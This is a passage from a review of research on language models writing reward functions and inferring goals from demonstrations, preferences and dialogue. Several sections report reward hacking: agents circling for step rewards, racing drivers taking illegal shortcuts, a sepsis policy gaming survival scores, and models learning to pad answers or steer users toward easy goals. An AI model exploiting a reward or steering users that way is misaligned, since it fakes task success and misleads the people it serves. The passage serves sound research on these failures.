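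Other researchers do use language models to infer reward code from demonstrations or preferences, and that work faces the harder question directly.

### When a person replaces the fitness function

One objection is that these systems automate only the easier half of the job, because the fitness function or the instruction already contains the answer. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) raise it against Eureka in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, arguing that people often don't have a fitness function and that writing one isn't necessarily simpler than writing the reward.

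Even in benchmark tasks, the written goal can conflict with F. Eureka's prompts used the official task descriptions where possible. The description of DoorOpenInward says that the hands must close an open door, but F gives its point when a distance variable for the door handles is above a threshold, presumably when the doors are open. GPT-4 writes candidate rewards from the description, and the search uses F to choose among them. If the description and F disagree, the search follows F, even if the designer meant the description.

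The best reply is that F is optional. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people intend and may not exist for open-ended tasks. They ran a version of Eureka in which a person described in words what the robot was doing wrong, and used it to teach a simulated humanoid to run. Twenty people unfamiliar with the project compared videos of this runner with videos of the best one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with feedback, although it was a little slower. F measured only forward progress, whereas the person's comments had led to a safer, more stable gait.

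So comments can supply something that F lacks. Whether this answers the objection depends on where the new idea comes from. In the running experiment it came from the person, who already knew that stability mattered or realised it while watching the video. The language model turned the comment into code but didn't suggest stability as something the person might want. People can also comment only on what they notice.

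The Gran Turismo study tests the reply on a much harder task, driving in a racing video game. The goal was stated only as "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the system trained drivers on five of them. GPT-4.1 compared the drivers in pairs, using videos and driving data, and chose the best. One of the researchers then commented on that driver, and GPT-4o used the comments in the next round.

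To evaluate the final drivers, the researchers measured how long each one spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They set limits at the worst values among five copies of GT Sophy, a superhuman driver that Sony had trained with expert-designed rewards. They repeated each version of the search ten times:

| Version of the search | Final drivers within the limits | Final drivers better than GT Sophy |
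|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the person who gave comments reduced sportsmanship far more than cutting the ten candidates to one. GPT-4.1 judged the drivers fairly well, agreeing with human experts 74 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. That apparently wasn't enough to guide the search over several rounds. The person was also an author of the study, so it is unclear how well a casual player's comments would work.

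The researchers added time off the track to the measure of sportsmanship after someone saw that some drivers were gaining an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. An F written in advance with collisions as its only measure of sportsmanship would have rewarded those drivers.

The candidates were also similar to one another. When the researchers adjusted the weights of the other generated rewards to match the best one as closely as possible, the average correlation was nearly 1. Most of the functions combined much the same terms in different proportions, so ten samples were mostly different weightings of one idea. That is adequate for tuning a reward towards a known goal, but a poor basis for guessing an unknown one.

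### High scores for the wrong behaviour

More recent evaluations have looked at how the generated code fails. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On an eight-by-eight version of that task, a single generated function raised the average success rate from 2.3 to 58.3 per cent. But results varied widely between functions, and in a crossed experiment the choice of function accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation, with a wide margin of error. On a task with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 38 per cent of the time with the generated reward and 64 per cent without it.

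One function for the key task gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collected a high reward and reached the goal about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers call this reward flooding. Ng, Harada and Russell had described in 1999 a form of bonus that avoids the problem, because it never changes which policy is best:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function that scores states, s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. When γ is 1, the bonuses cancel out for an agent that walks in a circle back to its starting state. The flawed function rewarded every lap. Generated rewards generally don't follow this form, so the best policy for the code isn't guaranteed to be the best one for the task.

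*medR* (2026) studies treatment policies that a system learns from recorded cases, without experimenting on patients. It compares its own method with reward code that several language models wrote from open-ended clinical prompts. The policy trained with GPT-5's code for sepsis scored a high 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on competence. *medR* interprets this as a sign that the policy pursued survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. The paper is promoting its own method and uses its own measures, but someone who looked only at survival would have called the code a success.

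To repair faulty reward functions, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained briefly with each one, checked the results for known kinds of failure, and asked the model to revise the code with the diagnosis in the prompt. Success rose to 97.6 per cent on the key task and from 31 to 87 per cent on a harder corridor task. When they gave the model only the results and asked for something better, success on the corridor task was 11.5 per cent. A fixed list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of the particular function, reached 70.7 per cent, so much of the gain came from advice the researchers had written beforehand.

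Their stricter test gave the first attempt the same advice and a complete description of the environment, and compared it with the refined version for three models. These are the average success rates over ten runs:

| Model | Task | First function | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Key and door | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Corridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | Key and door | 91.1% | 99.9% |
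| Opus 5 | Corridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Key and door | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Corridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a newer model and a full description, the first reward function was often already good, and the evidence that a search improves it is weaker than the 2023 papers suggested. However, these tests used small grid worlds, while Eureka's gains came on much harder robot tasks.

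The check for reward flooding also depends on knowing the goal. It flags a problem when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time. Without a separate record of success, the agent walking in circles would look like a well-trained one. When the researchers applied the check to simulated running robots, which have no yes-or-no measure of success, the program recorded a success rate of zero throughout. After every round, it reported reward hacking, meaning that the agent was exploiting the reward without doing the task. In response, the model removed parts of the reward that had been working.

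## Recovering unstated goals from demonstrations and preferences

When nobody has stated the goal, there is no separate record of success, so a reward function can be checked only against recordings of someone doing the task or people's choices between pairs of options. Researchers have had language models write reward hypotheses from this evidence, as code or as English principles, and have scored the hypotheses by how well they fit the same evidence. This score serves the same purpose as the fitness function in Eureka's search.

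### Reward code from recordings of an expert

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start with recordings of an expert at work and look for a reward function that explains them. In their experiments, the language model's prompt contains no description of the environment and none of its source code. The search works as follows:

1. The system collects recordings of the expert and recordings of an agent that acts at random. Each recording is a series of states, such as the positions of a robot's joints. Expert states count as positive examples and the others as negative ones. The language model can first pick out the expert states that actually solve the task, and the rest then count as negative.
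2. The model reads some of the expert recordings and writes a first set of Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
3. The system scores each function by how well it separates positive from negative examples.
4. It picks functions to revise, favouring those with high scores. The language model sees the code, some states that the function scored badly and the numbers it gave them, and writes a new version. The system keeps the best of the old and new functions and repeats this for up to 100 rounds.
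5. The system trains an agent on the best function for a limited time, adds the agent's recordings to the negative examples and returns to step 3.

The score of a function r is

f(r) = average of log D(s) over positive states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy takes action a in state s. D(s) works as an estimate of the probability that the state came from the expert. If π is 0.5 everywhere, a function that returns zero for every state has a D of two thirds throughout and scores about −1.5. A function that returns 3 for the expert's states and −3 for the others scores about −0.12. The highest possible score is 0.

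Unlike a Bayesian likelihood, GRACE's score measures only how well a function separates the expert's states from the rest, so a function that detects some incidental feature of the expert's recordings can score as well as one that captures the goal. Step 5 provides some protection, because an agent trained on a faulty function may find ways to earn a high reward that no expert used, and the next revision then has to score them lower. But the agent's successful runs are also labeled negative, so the labels become less reliable as the agent improves.

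### How well GRACE recovered the goals

On MuJoCo, a physics simulator, Sapora and colleagues used four robots that hop, walk or run. Unlike the other experiments, this one included step 5, which the system ran ten times. They compared GRACE with GAIL, an older method in which a neural network learns to tell the expert from the learner and so provides the reward. The figures are average returns, and Sapora and colleagues also tested GAIL with only ten demonstrations:

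| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 1,902 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 790 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 3,871 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 4,772 | 6,521 |

GRACE roughly matched GAIL trained on 200 demonstrations for three robots and did worse on the humanoid. The researchers suspect that the language model has trouble reading the long lists of numbers in the humanoid's state. Their results table gives the number of demonstrations for GAIL but not for GRACE, so it doesn't show how much data GRACE saved on these tasks. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

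BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball or opening a door. GRACE used eight expert recordings per task, while GAIL used 2,000. With eight negative recordings as well, GRACE's reward code distinguished unseen expert recordings from random ones with 59 per cent accuracy after one expert recording, 81 per cent after four and 100 per cent after eight. When one reward function had to cover many tasks, agents trained on GRACE's code succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the true reward and 31 per cent for GAIL. Because that function also received the instruction as text, GRACE only had to work out what the instruction meant on the grid, which is easier than working out the whole goal.

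One function printed in the paper shows how a hypothesis changed. An early version gave full reward when the agent stood next to the target object or had picked it up, which removed it from the grid. A later version required the target to be in the cell directly in front of the agent.

The language model may have seen public BabyAI tasks during training, so the researchers wrote three new ones. In one, the agent must open the door whose colour matches a key. Agents trained on GRACE's code did this 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. The other two tasks are hard to interpret, because even agents trained on the true reward succeeded 9 per cent of the time on one and never on the other. GRACE's strong results therefore come almost entirely from tasks that the model could have recognised.

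GRACE also inferred some goals incorrectly. For the task of opening two doors in a given order, it often proposed code that ignored the order. For the task of moving two balls to opposite rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls wherever they landed. Random agents rarely open two doors in the wrong order or drop two balls in the wrong rooms, so the negative examples probably did not rule out these functions. Sapora and colleagues report that a single relevant negative recording easily fixes such errors. But someone must first know which recording is relevant, or the search must find it in step 5.

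The third test used recordings of people operating a phone's Clock app, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks. A fifth of these were held back for testing. The reward code separated the examples perfectly. In the online training runs, however, success rates stayed at around 70 per cent with both GRACE's reward and the true one, so the runs are weak evidence that the recovered reward taught the agent much. The printed timer function gives full reward as soon as the display shows the requested time, even if the timer isn't running. The negative recordings came from other apps, such as the calculator, so they can't show whether the user also wanted the timer started.

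### Choosing the best and worst video

People can often recognise what they want without being able to demonstrate it. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in In-Context Preference Learning, a method that puts people's preferences into a language model's prompt. The model first writes six working reward functions from a task description and the simulator's code. The system trains an agent on each one and makes a video of the result, and a person picks the best and worst videos. The model then receives the two reward functions behind those videos, along with information on how each of their terms behaved during training and how the best functions changed from round to round. It uses these to write six new functions.

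After five rounds, the person compares the five winners. Each round takes nine comparisons, five to pick the best of six and four to pick the worst of the other five. The five rounds take 45 comparisons and the final choice takes four more, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues first simulated the person with a program that always picked the agent with the higher task score. On nine robot tasks, they compared ICPL with three older methods that learn a neural reward model from scratch. With up to 15,000 comparisons, the older methods matched ICPL only on the two easiest tasks. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the best older method scored 0.32, while ICPL scored 13.2 and Eureka, which had access to the true scores, scored 11.5.

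Much of that advantage came from the task description. The researchers also had the language model write 30 functions with no feedback at all, and the best of them did nearly as well on several tasks. They then recruited volunteers who had no experience with the tasks:

| Task | 30 functions, no feedback | Simulated preferences | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
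| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Feedback from real people improved results by 18.4 per cent on average, but by only about 1 per cent on the humanoid and the Allegro hand. These figures are based on the best scores from repeated runs, and the spread between runs was often larger than the improvement. The trials with people used GPT-4o, but the scores without feedback are the ones reported for the simulated experiments, which used an older GPT-4. Part of the gain may therefore come from the newer model.

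The clearest case of an unstated goal was making a humanoid "jump like a real human", for which the researchers had no measure of success. Early reward functions mostly produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. After rounds of preference feedback, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. A clear majority of twenty other volunteers preferred the robot trained with this feedback to the one trained without it.

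Preferences, like the comments given to Eureka, are limited to what a person notices in the videos. Yu and colleagues left a robotic dog out of the trials because viewers couldn't tell whether it was following its commands. The person also has to choose among six videos even if none shows the wanted behaviour. The language model interprets the preferences, and the method has no step that checks whether a new reward function would have ranked all the earlier videos as the person did.

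### Features from language, weights from demonstrations

Chen and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, argue that language models are good at naming what matters in a task but bad at deciding how much each thing matters. Their system gives a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, a short task description, the environment's code and pictures of a demonstration. For a robot opening a cabinet, the pictures are four frames from the start of the movement to the open door. The model writes code for the features, φ₁ to φₙ, and the reward is their weighted sum:

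R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₙφₙ(s)

Inverse reinforcement learning then sets the weights. The system trains a policy on the current reward and totals each feature over the policy's runs and over the demonstrations. It raises a feature's weight if the total is higher in the demonstrations and lowers it if the total is lower. After several rounds, it shows the language model the remaining differences and asks for better features. Chen and Gombolay report 42.3 per cent better task success than earlier methods on standard robot benchmarks, and 41.3 per cent better generalisation to altered versions of the tasks.

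Bobu and colleagues' robot arm had no feature for distance from people. A vision-language model that sees a person next to the arm might write one. If it doesn't, comparing the robot's behavior with the demonstrations may not reveal the omission, because the system makes that comparison with the features the model has already written. For example, if the model wrote features only for the height and angle of the cup, a robot could match the demonstrations on both while carrying the cup too close to the person.

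Masked IRL, a related method, uses a language model to mark which parts of the robot's state are relevant to the user's instruction, then trains the reward function to ignore the others. This leaves fewer reward functions that fit a small set of demonstrations by coincidence, provided the instruction mentions or implies everything that matters.

### Principles that reproduce people's choices

Companies train chatbots on large sets of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. The pairs don't say why. In constitutional AI, engineers write a list of principles, a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go the other way and look for a constitution that would lead a language model to make the choices already in the data. Their measure of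 success is

agreement = pairs on which the model, following the constitution, picks the answer the person preferred / all pairs

and they look for the constitution of at most n principles with the highest agreement. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one pair and the preferred answer, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Two different prompts make the proposals more varied.
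2. **Cluster.** The system groups principles with similar meanings, which it compares through numerical representations like those in Ellis's learned prior.
3. **Remove duplicates.** It keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group.
4. **Test.** For each principle and each pair, a language model answers that the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. **Filter.** The system drops principles that apply to less than 10 per cent of the pairs or do more harm than good, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

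The filter keeps the list short and general, but it can also remove a rare goal that matters. If someone's concern for the accounts department's log lines decided 5 of 100 choices between repairs, the system would drop the principle describing that concern, even if it predicted all five choices correctly.

The researchers first made small sets of 30 pairs from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. The constitutions often came close to these rules, and a model given them agreed with the labels more often than a model that just picked the answer it judged better. The researchers then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human preferences about chatbot answers. With the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with people about equally often with and without a constitution, so this test doesn't show that the constitution helped.

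When the preference labels were reversed, a constitution written from 65 pairs raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels on 65 new pairs from 27 to 66 per cent. With 324 pairs for writing the constitution and 324 for testing it, agreement rose from 34 to 61 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even with the constitutions GPT-4o had written. Without the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset tried, and the model did no better than chance on the reversed labels.

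Constitutions can also describe differences between people. For two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, researchers derived three principles each from 9 and 12 choices. Each user's principles improved agreement with that user's choices but transferred poorly to the other's. In PRISM, a dataset of opinions from people around the world, one group's constitutions favoured concise answers, and another group's often asked for more detail. For these small samples, the researchers measured agreement on the same choices from which they had derived the principles. They consider this acceptable for describing the data, but it gives little evidence of what those people would choose next.

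### From a list of principles to a decision

Suppose the constitution for the online shop's coding agent contains two principles: keep function arguments unchanged, and make the smallest edit. They conflict over the second bug, which had a two-line and a twelve-line repair, and the constitution doesn't rank them. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the language model that applies the constitution decides which principle takes priority.

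*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much verdicts depend on the method used to apply a list of principles. Using six language models and three preference datasets, the study kept each list fixed and compared two methods. In one, a language model read the whole list and gave a verdict. In the other, the model judged each principle separately and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on 73.4 per cent of new pairs. The first matched people's choices 64.5 per cent of the time and the second 60.7 per cent, so they would have agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs if their errors were independent. The list therefore does constrain the outcome, but more than a quarter of the verdicts depended on the method.

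Different models also interpreted the principles differently, though much of their disagreement was ordinary inconsistency between runs. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they favoured the same answer about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 80.5 per cent for repeated runs of the same model.

Clifford and colleagues then tried to improve the principles. Their version runs an early test of each proposed principle on a sample of pairs and discards the weak ones. For a mediocre principle, it shows the language model examples where the principle succeeded and failed, so that the model can rewrite it. The original method proposed principles such as preferring the answer with "more specific hashtags". The rewritten principles include conditions, such as preferring concrete feature details except when the prompt asks for brevity. Agreement between the language model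 and the majority vote rose to 78.4 per cent, and the vote became about as accurate as the model (64.6 against 65.5 per cent). Agreement between models barely changed, at 73.0 per cent.

When a language model follows a constitution, its accuracy is hard to attribute to the constitution, because a capable model can ignore a useless principle, interpret a vague one generously and rely on its own judgment of what makes a good answer. A majority vote over the principles can't do this, and the gap in accuracy between the two methods shrank when the principles improved. To measure what the constitution itself contributes, researchers can compare the model's accuracy with and without it, as Findeis and colleagues did, or apply the constitution with a simple rule.

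### What a good fit shows

A hypothesis can fit the evidence used to find it but predict new cases poorly. In one of Clifford and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek v3.1 produced 30 principles that were right, on average, 88 per cent of the time on the training pairs where they applied, but 59 per cent of the time on new pairs. Half of these principles applied to about two or fewer of the 520 training pairs, so they could easily be right by luck.

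Testing on new pairs from the same source catches hypotheses that fit by luck, but it can miss a wrong goal that rarely leads to a different choice. If two hypotheses disagree on one pair in a hundred, a test set of 65 pairs has a 52 per cent chance of containing no such pair. With 324 pairs, the chance falls to 4 per cent. Even then, one or two choices by a person who sometimes clicks the wrong button would be weak evidence. If the hypotheses never disagree on pairs from that source, telling them apart requires a separating test, a case built so that they predict different choices.

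In practice, different explanations can fit people's choices equally well. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method on PRISM with two language models, and the resulting constitutions matched 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of people's choices on new pairs. DeepSeek's principles included showing understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving advice on cash flow. Two chatbots trained to follow these lists would probably behave differently, but the agreement scores are too close to justify preferring either list. Both lists also fail to predict about a third of the choices, either because people are inconsistent or because neither list contains what they cared about.

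A principle can also predict people's choices without being what they want. Findeis and colleagues found that a preference for answers that are "overly lengthy" and lack brevity matched 57 per cent of choices on both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, though few people would say they want such answers. Longer answers may contain more of what people do want, or people may be swayed by length without noticing. The researchers stress that a match doesn't show that the annotators used the principle. The match is still useful to know about, because a model trained on the same choices could learn to pad its answers. A good fit is enough to find such side effects in a dataset, but a list without any such principles doesn't prove that the dataset has none.

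The best argument for trusting a hypothesis that fits well is that it is short. A neural network with millions of parameters can memorise eight recordings, but a short program that separates them and also works on unseen recordings is less likely to have done so by accident. Shortness doesn't help against proxies, which are often simpler than the goal, as "drop both balls" is simpler to program than "drop each ball in the right room".

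Another advantage of written hypotheses is that a person can read them. Someone who knows that the order of the doors matters can see that GRACE's code ignores it, which would be hard to see in a neural network's weights. But the reader has to know what to look for, and the printed timer function is more than 200 lines long.

Training an agent on the recovered reward is a harder test than checking the reward against more recordings, because the agent looks for high scores in situations the expert never entered. On the matching-door task, GRACE's code separated expert from random recordings perfectly, yet agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward. The code may have expressed the wrong goal, or the right goal in a form that was hard to learn from. Sapora and colleagues could measure this shortfall only because BabyAI has a true reward. Yu and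 colleagues had no true reward for the humanoid's jump, so they had to ask twenty people to judge it.

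## Goals kept as sentences during a conversation

GRACE and Inverse Constitutional AI work only from finished records, but an assistant talking with a person can also ask what they mean, or act on a guess and see whether they object. Researchers usually formalize this situation as an assistance game.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and θ, a description of the human's goal. Only the human knows θ, which stays the same throughout the game. The robot knows Θ, the set of possible values of θ, and how probable each one is at the start.

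The human and the robot share a reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In the paper's example, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose all values of θ are equally likely beforehand and the human's is 0.52. The most valuable pair the human can make is two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that assumes the human picked the most valuable pair learns only that θ is above a half, so it estimates 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot estimates a half and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

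Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally while remembering only the current state and its belief, the probability it gives each member of Θ. So the robot's memory cannot hold a preference for drawing pins, or for quieter machines, unless the designer put it in Θ.

The set of possible goals, Θ, can be very large. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. There were over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. A simulated builder working alone completed 70.8 per cent of a house using 200 building actions. With the assistant, it completed 79.8 per cent using 158. The assistant also saved real players a significant number of actions. But every goal in the game is a grid of blocks, which cannot describe a player's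 wish to build the roof personally. *AssistanceZero* suggests that the goal θ for a coding task could be the set of tests the program should pass, which would leave out most wishes about how the code should read.

### Goals that appear during the conversation

The example of the shopper who rules out dairy only when asked comes from *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, in which Ma and colleagues extend the game to cover such cases. In the standard version, the goal is one shopping cart from a predefined set, and the assistant keeps a probability for each cart in the set.

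Their open-universe assistance game replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. The shopper's set starts with one goal and gains others during the conversation, such as "no dairy" or a favourite brand. A goal leaves the set once the assistant has satisfied it. The game's rules now include probabilities for how the set will change, and the reward is the number of active goals that are satisfied. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the user's hidden intent can change at every turn.

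This reward is crude. It gives "no dairy" the same weight as a preferred brand of flour, even for someone with an allergy. It could also favour an assistant that steers the shopper towards goals that are easy to satisfy, because what the assistant says can affect which goals the shopper adopts. Computing the best strategy for this game would be intractable, so Ma and colleagues use a practical method called GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), which keeps a short list of candidate goals in English and uses language models to update it.

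### Judging goals by role-play

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of GOOD, first presented in 2024, that stays closer to Bayes' rule. A language model plays a person with each candidate goal in turn, and the system calculates how likely that person would be to say what the user actually said. Someone who wants cocoa is more likely to say "I'd like something sweet" than someone who wants noodles.

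The system also includes a candidate called the "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person without a stated goal. Suppose the user asks for something refreshing, and the model gives these words a probability of two in a million when it plays the cocoa drinker and one in a million when it plays the noodle eater. With only those two candidates and equal priors, cocoa gets 67 per cent, although neither goal fits. If the words have a probability of seven in a million for the person with no stated goal, the Unspecified Goal gets 70 per cent when it is added with the same prior. Whenever it is the most probable candidate, the system asks a language model to propose new goals.

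This lets the system detect a poor list, which an ordinary posterior can't do. But it needs the probability of every word the user said, which the researchers could get only from open models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that these probabilities can also depend on typos and text length. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) uses the same kind of role-play and averages the score over the words of the reply, so that long replies don't score worse just for being long.

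Human raters didn't score the early version's shopping carts or household robot actions significantly higher than those of an assistant that just planned from the conversation. There were only 13 human evaluations for shopping and 19 for the robot.

### How GOOD ranks goals

The later version replaces word probabilities with comparisons. After a round of dialogue, it works as follows:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads the conversation and the current candidates, and writes several new ones. Each candidate is a list of up to eight goals, which may include things the person hasn't said.
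2. **Remove.** The model drops lists that have become irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or repetitive.
3. **Compare.** The system samples 30 per cent of the possible pairs of lists and asks the model which list better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If the model finds both equally likely, each gets a win, and if it finds both equally unlikely, each gets a loss.
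4. **Estimate.** The system models each list's true win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate.
5. **Act or ask.** A planning model receives the lists that pass two thresholds as certain and the others as uncertain. It acts only on the certain ones and can ask about the rest.

For step 4, α is the number of win points plus one and β the number of loss points plus one. The estimated win rate and its variance are

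mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

A list counts as certain if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance at most 0.02. Three outright wins and no losses are enough, with a mean of 7/8, or 0.875, and a variance of 0.012. Two wins and no losses give a mean of only 5/6, or 0.83. After a single loss, a list needs eight wins to qualify. With ten lists, each takes part in about three comparisons, so a list will usually have to win all of its comparisons to qualify.

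A list can have a high win rate without being right, because it only has to beat its rivals. GOOD partly protects against this in two ways. Both lists in a comparison can lose, so a poor list doesn't gain from facing a worse one if the model recognises that both are poor. The system also keeps a placeholder for an undefined "other" goal, which the model should choose when the alternative is unlikely.

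In a simpler variant, the system skips the tournament and asks the model to name the most likely list.

### Shopping, housework and code

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on shopping for groceries, operating a simulated household robot, writing Python functions and fixing five reported software faults. The first three tasks each had ten written user profiles. One shopper, Zoe, is a marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake. GPT-4o-mini played the users, with instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly. The baselines planned from either the whole conversation or a summary of it, without an explicit list of goals.

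In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the final task, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The result is modest because the researchers tried seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each baseline, so one may have come out ahead by luck.

Language models also did most of the scoring. GOOD's largest lead was on interpretability, but the judge's instructions treated the absence of visible goal reasoning as a failure, so the baselines could hardly have done well. To check the judge, the researchers had people score some results from an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the same instructions. These are the average scores for the final shopping carts and the robot's actions, as percentages:

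| Task and method | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries, whole conversation | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| Groceries, GOOD with comparisons | 74.8 | 81.6 |
| Groceries, GOOD with one prompt | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| Robot, whole conversation | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Robot, GOOD with comparisons | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| Robot, GOOD with one prompt | 61.9 | 48.1 |

People preferred both versions of GOOD to the baseline, which is better evidence than the early version had. The reported correlations between people and the judge, 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot, are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because each comes from only three pairs of averages. For the robot, the judge put the version with comparisons 28 points ahead of the version with one prompt, while people's judgments of the two differed by less than 2 points.

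The scoring formula for the carts also penalizes some mistakes too lightly. Forbidden ingredients account for 30 per cent of Zoe's score, and a single one reduces that part from 10 to 3. An otherwise perfect cart with a bag of almonds in it would get 8 out of 10.

The simulated users are a bigger limitation. Each profile was complete before the conversation started, so the user gradually revealed fixed preferences instead of working out new ones. These experiments test whether GOOD can uncover hidden goals, but provide little evidence about goals that people form while talking, the kind that motivated the change to the game. The profiles were also written in English, so every goal in them could already be expressed in a sentence.

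### Ranking without the right answer

One experiment separates ranking candidates from writing them. Ma and colleagues took 30 questions from a multiple-choice science dataset, each with five possible answers, and treated the answers as goals.

In one condition, the list contained four rephrasings of each answer, 20 candidates in all, and a method was right if it ranked any of the four correct ones first. In the other, a language model saw the question without its options and wrote ten candidates of its own. A method was then right if its top candidate matched the true answer. The researchers also had models answer the question directly, without any candidates. These are the average percentages of correct answers over three runs:

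| Method | Right answer in the list | Candidates written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Name the most likely, GPT-5.4-mini | 58.9 | 32.2 |
| Name the most likely, GPT-4.1-mini | 63.3 | 34.4 |
| Give each a probability, GPT-5.4-mini | 61.1 | 26.7 |
| Give each a probability, GPT-4.1-mini | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Answer the question directly | – | 36.7 |
| Answer from a summary of the question | – | 33.3 |

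When the right answer was in the list, pairwise comparison got every question right, while the simpler prompts got about six in ten. When a model had to write the candidates, pairwise comparison did about as well as no ranking. With 30 questions, a score of 33.3 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy from about 19 to 51 per cent, so chance could explain the small differences in the right-hand column, but not the fall from 100 to 33.3 per cent.

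The simplest explanation is that the right answer usually wasn't among the ten. If pairwise comparison always finds the right answer when it is present, the model wrote it for only about a third of the questions. The assumption that the model writes the right hypothesis within its budget fails, and a better ranking method can't make up for that.

The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the conditions differ in other ways. The wrong options in the original list came from the dataset, while those in the generated list were written by a language model as plausible answers. A ranking model may also rate these mistakes as plausible and place one above the correct answer. The results show how often the top candidate was right, but not how often any of the ten was right. Wang and colleagues did a similar check on ARC, where people looked for a correct rule among GPT-4's 64 candidates.

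Removing the options may also make some questions unanswerable, such as "Which of these statements is true?" If the dataset contains many such questions, the low scores partly reflect missing information and are a weaker measure of the model's ability to propose answers.

Science questions also differ from human goals because each has one correct answer fixed beforehand, whereas a cake can satisfy a shopper in several ways. The test had no conversation either. A shopper whose assistant has missed the dairy problem may mention it when asked about milk, and the next round of proposals can then include it. So the figure of 33.3 per cent doesn't estimate how often GOOD would miss a real person's goal.

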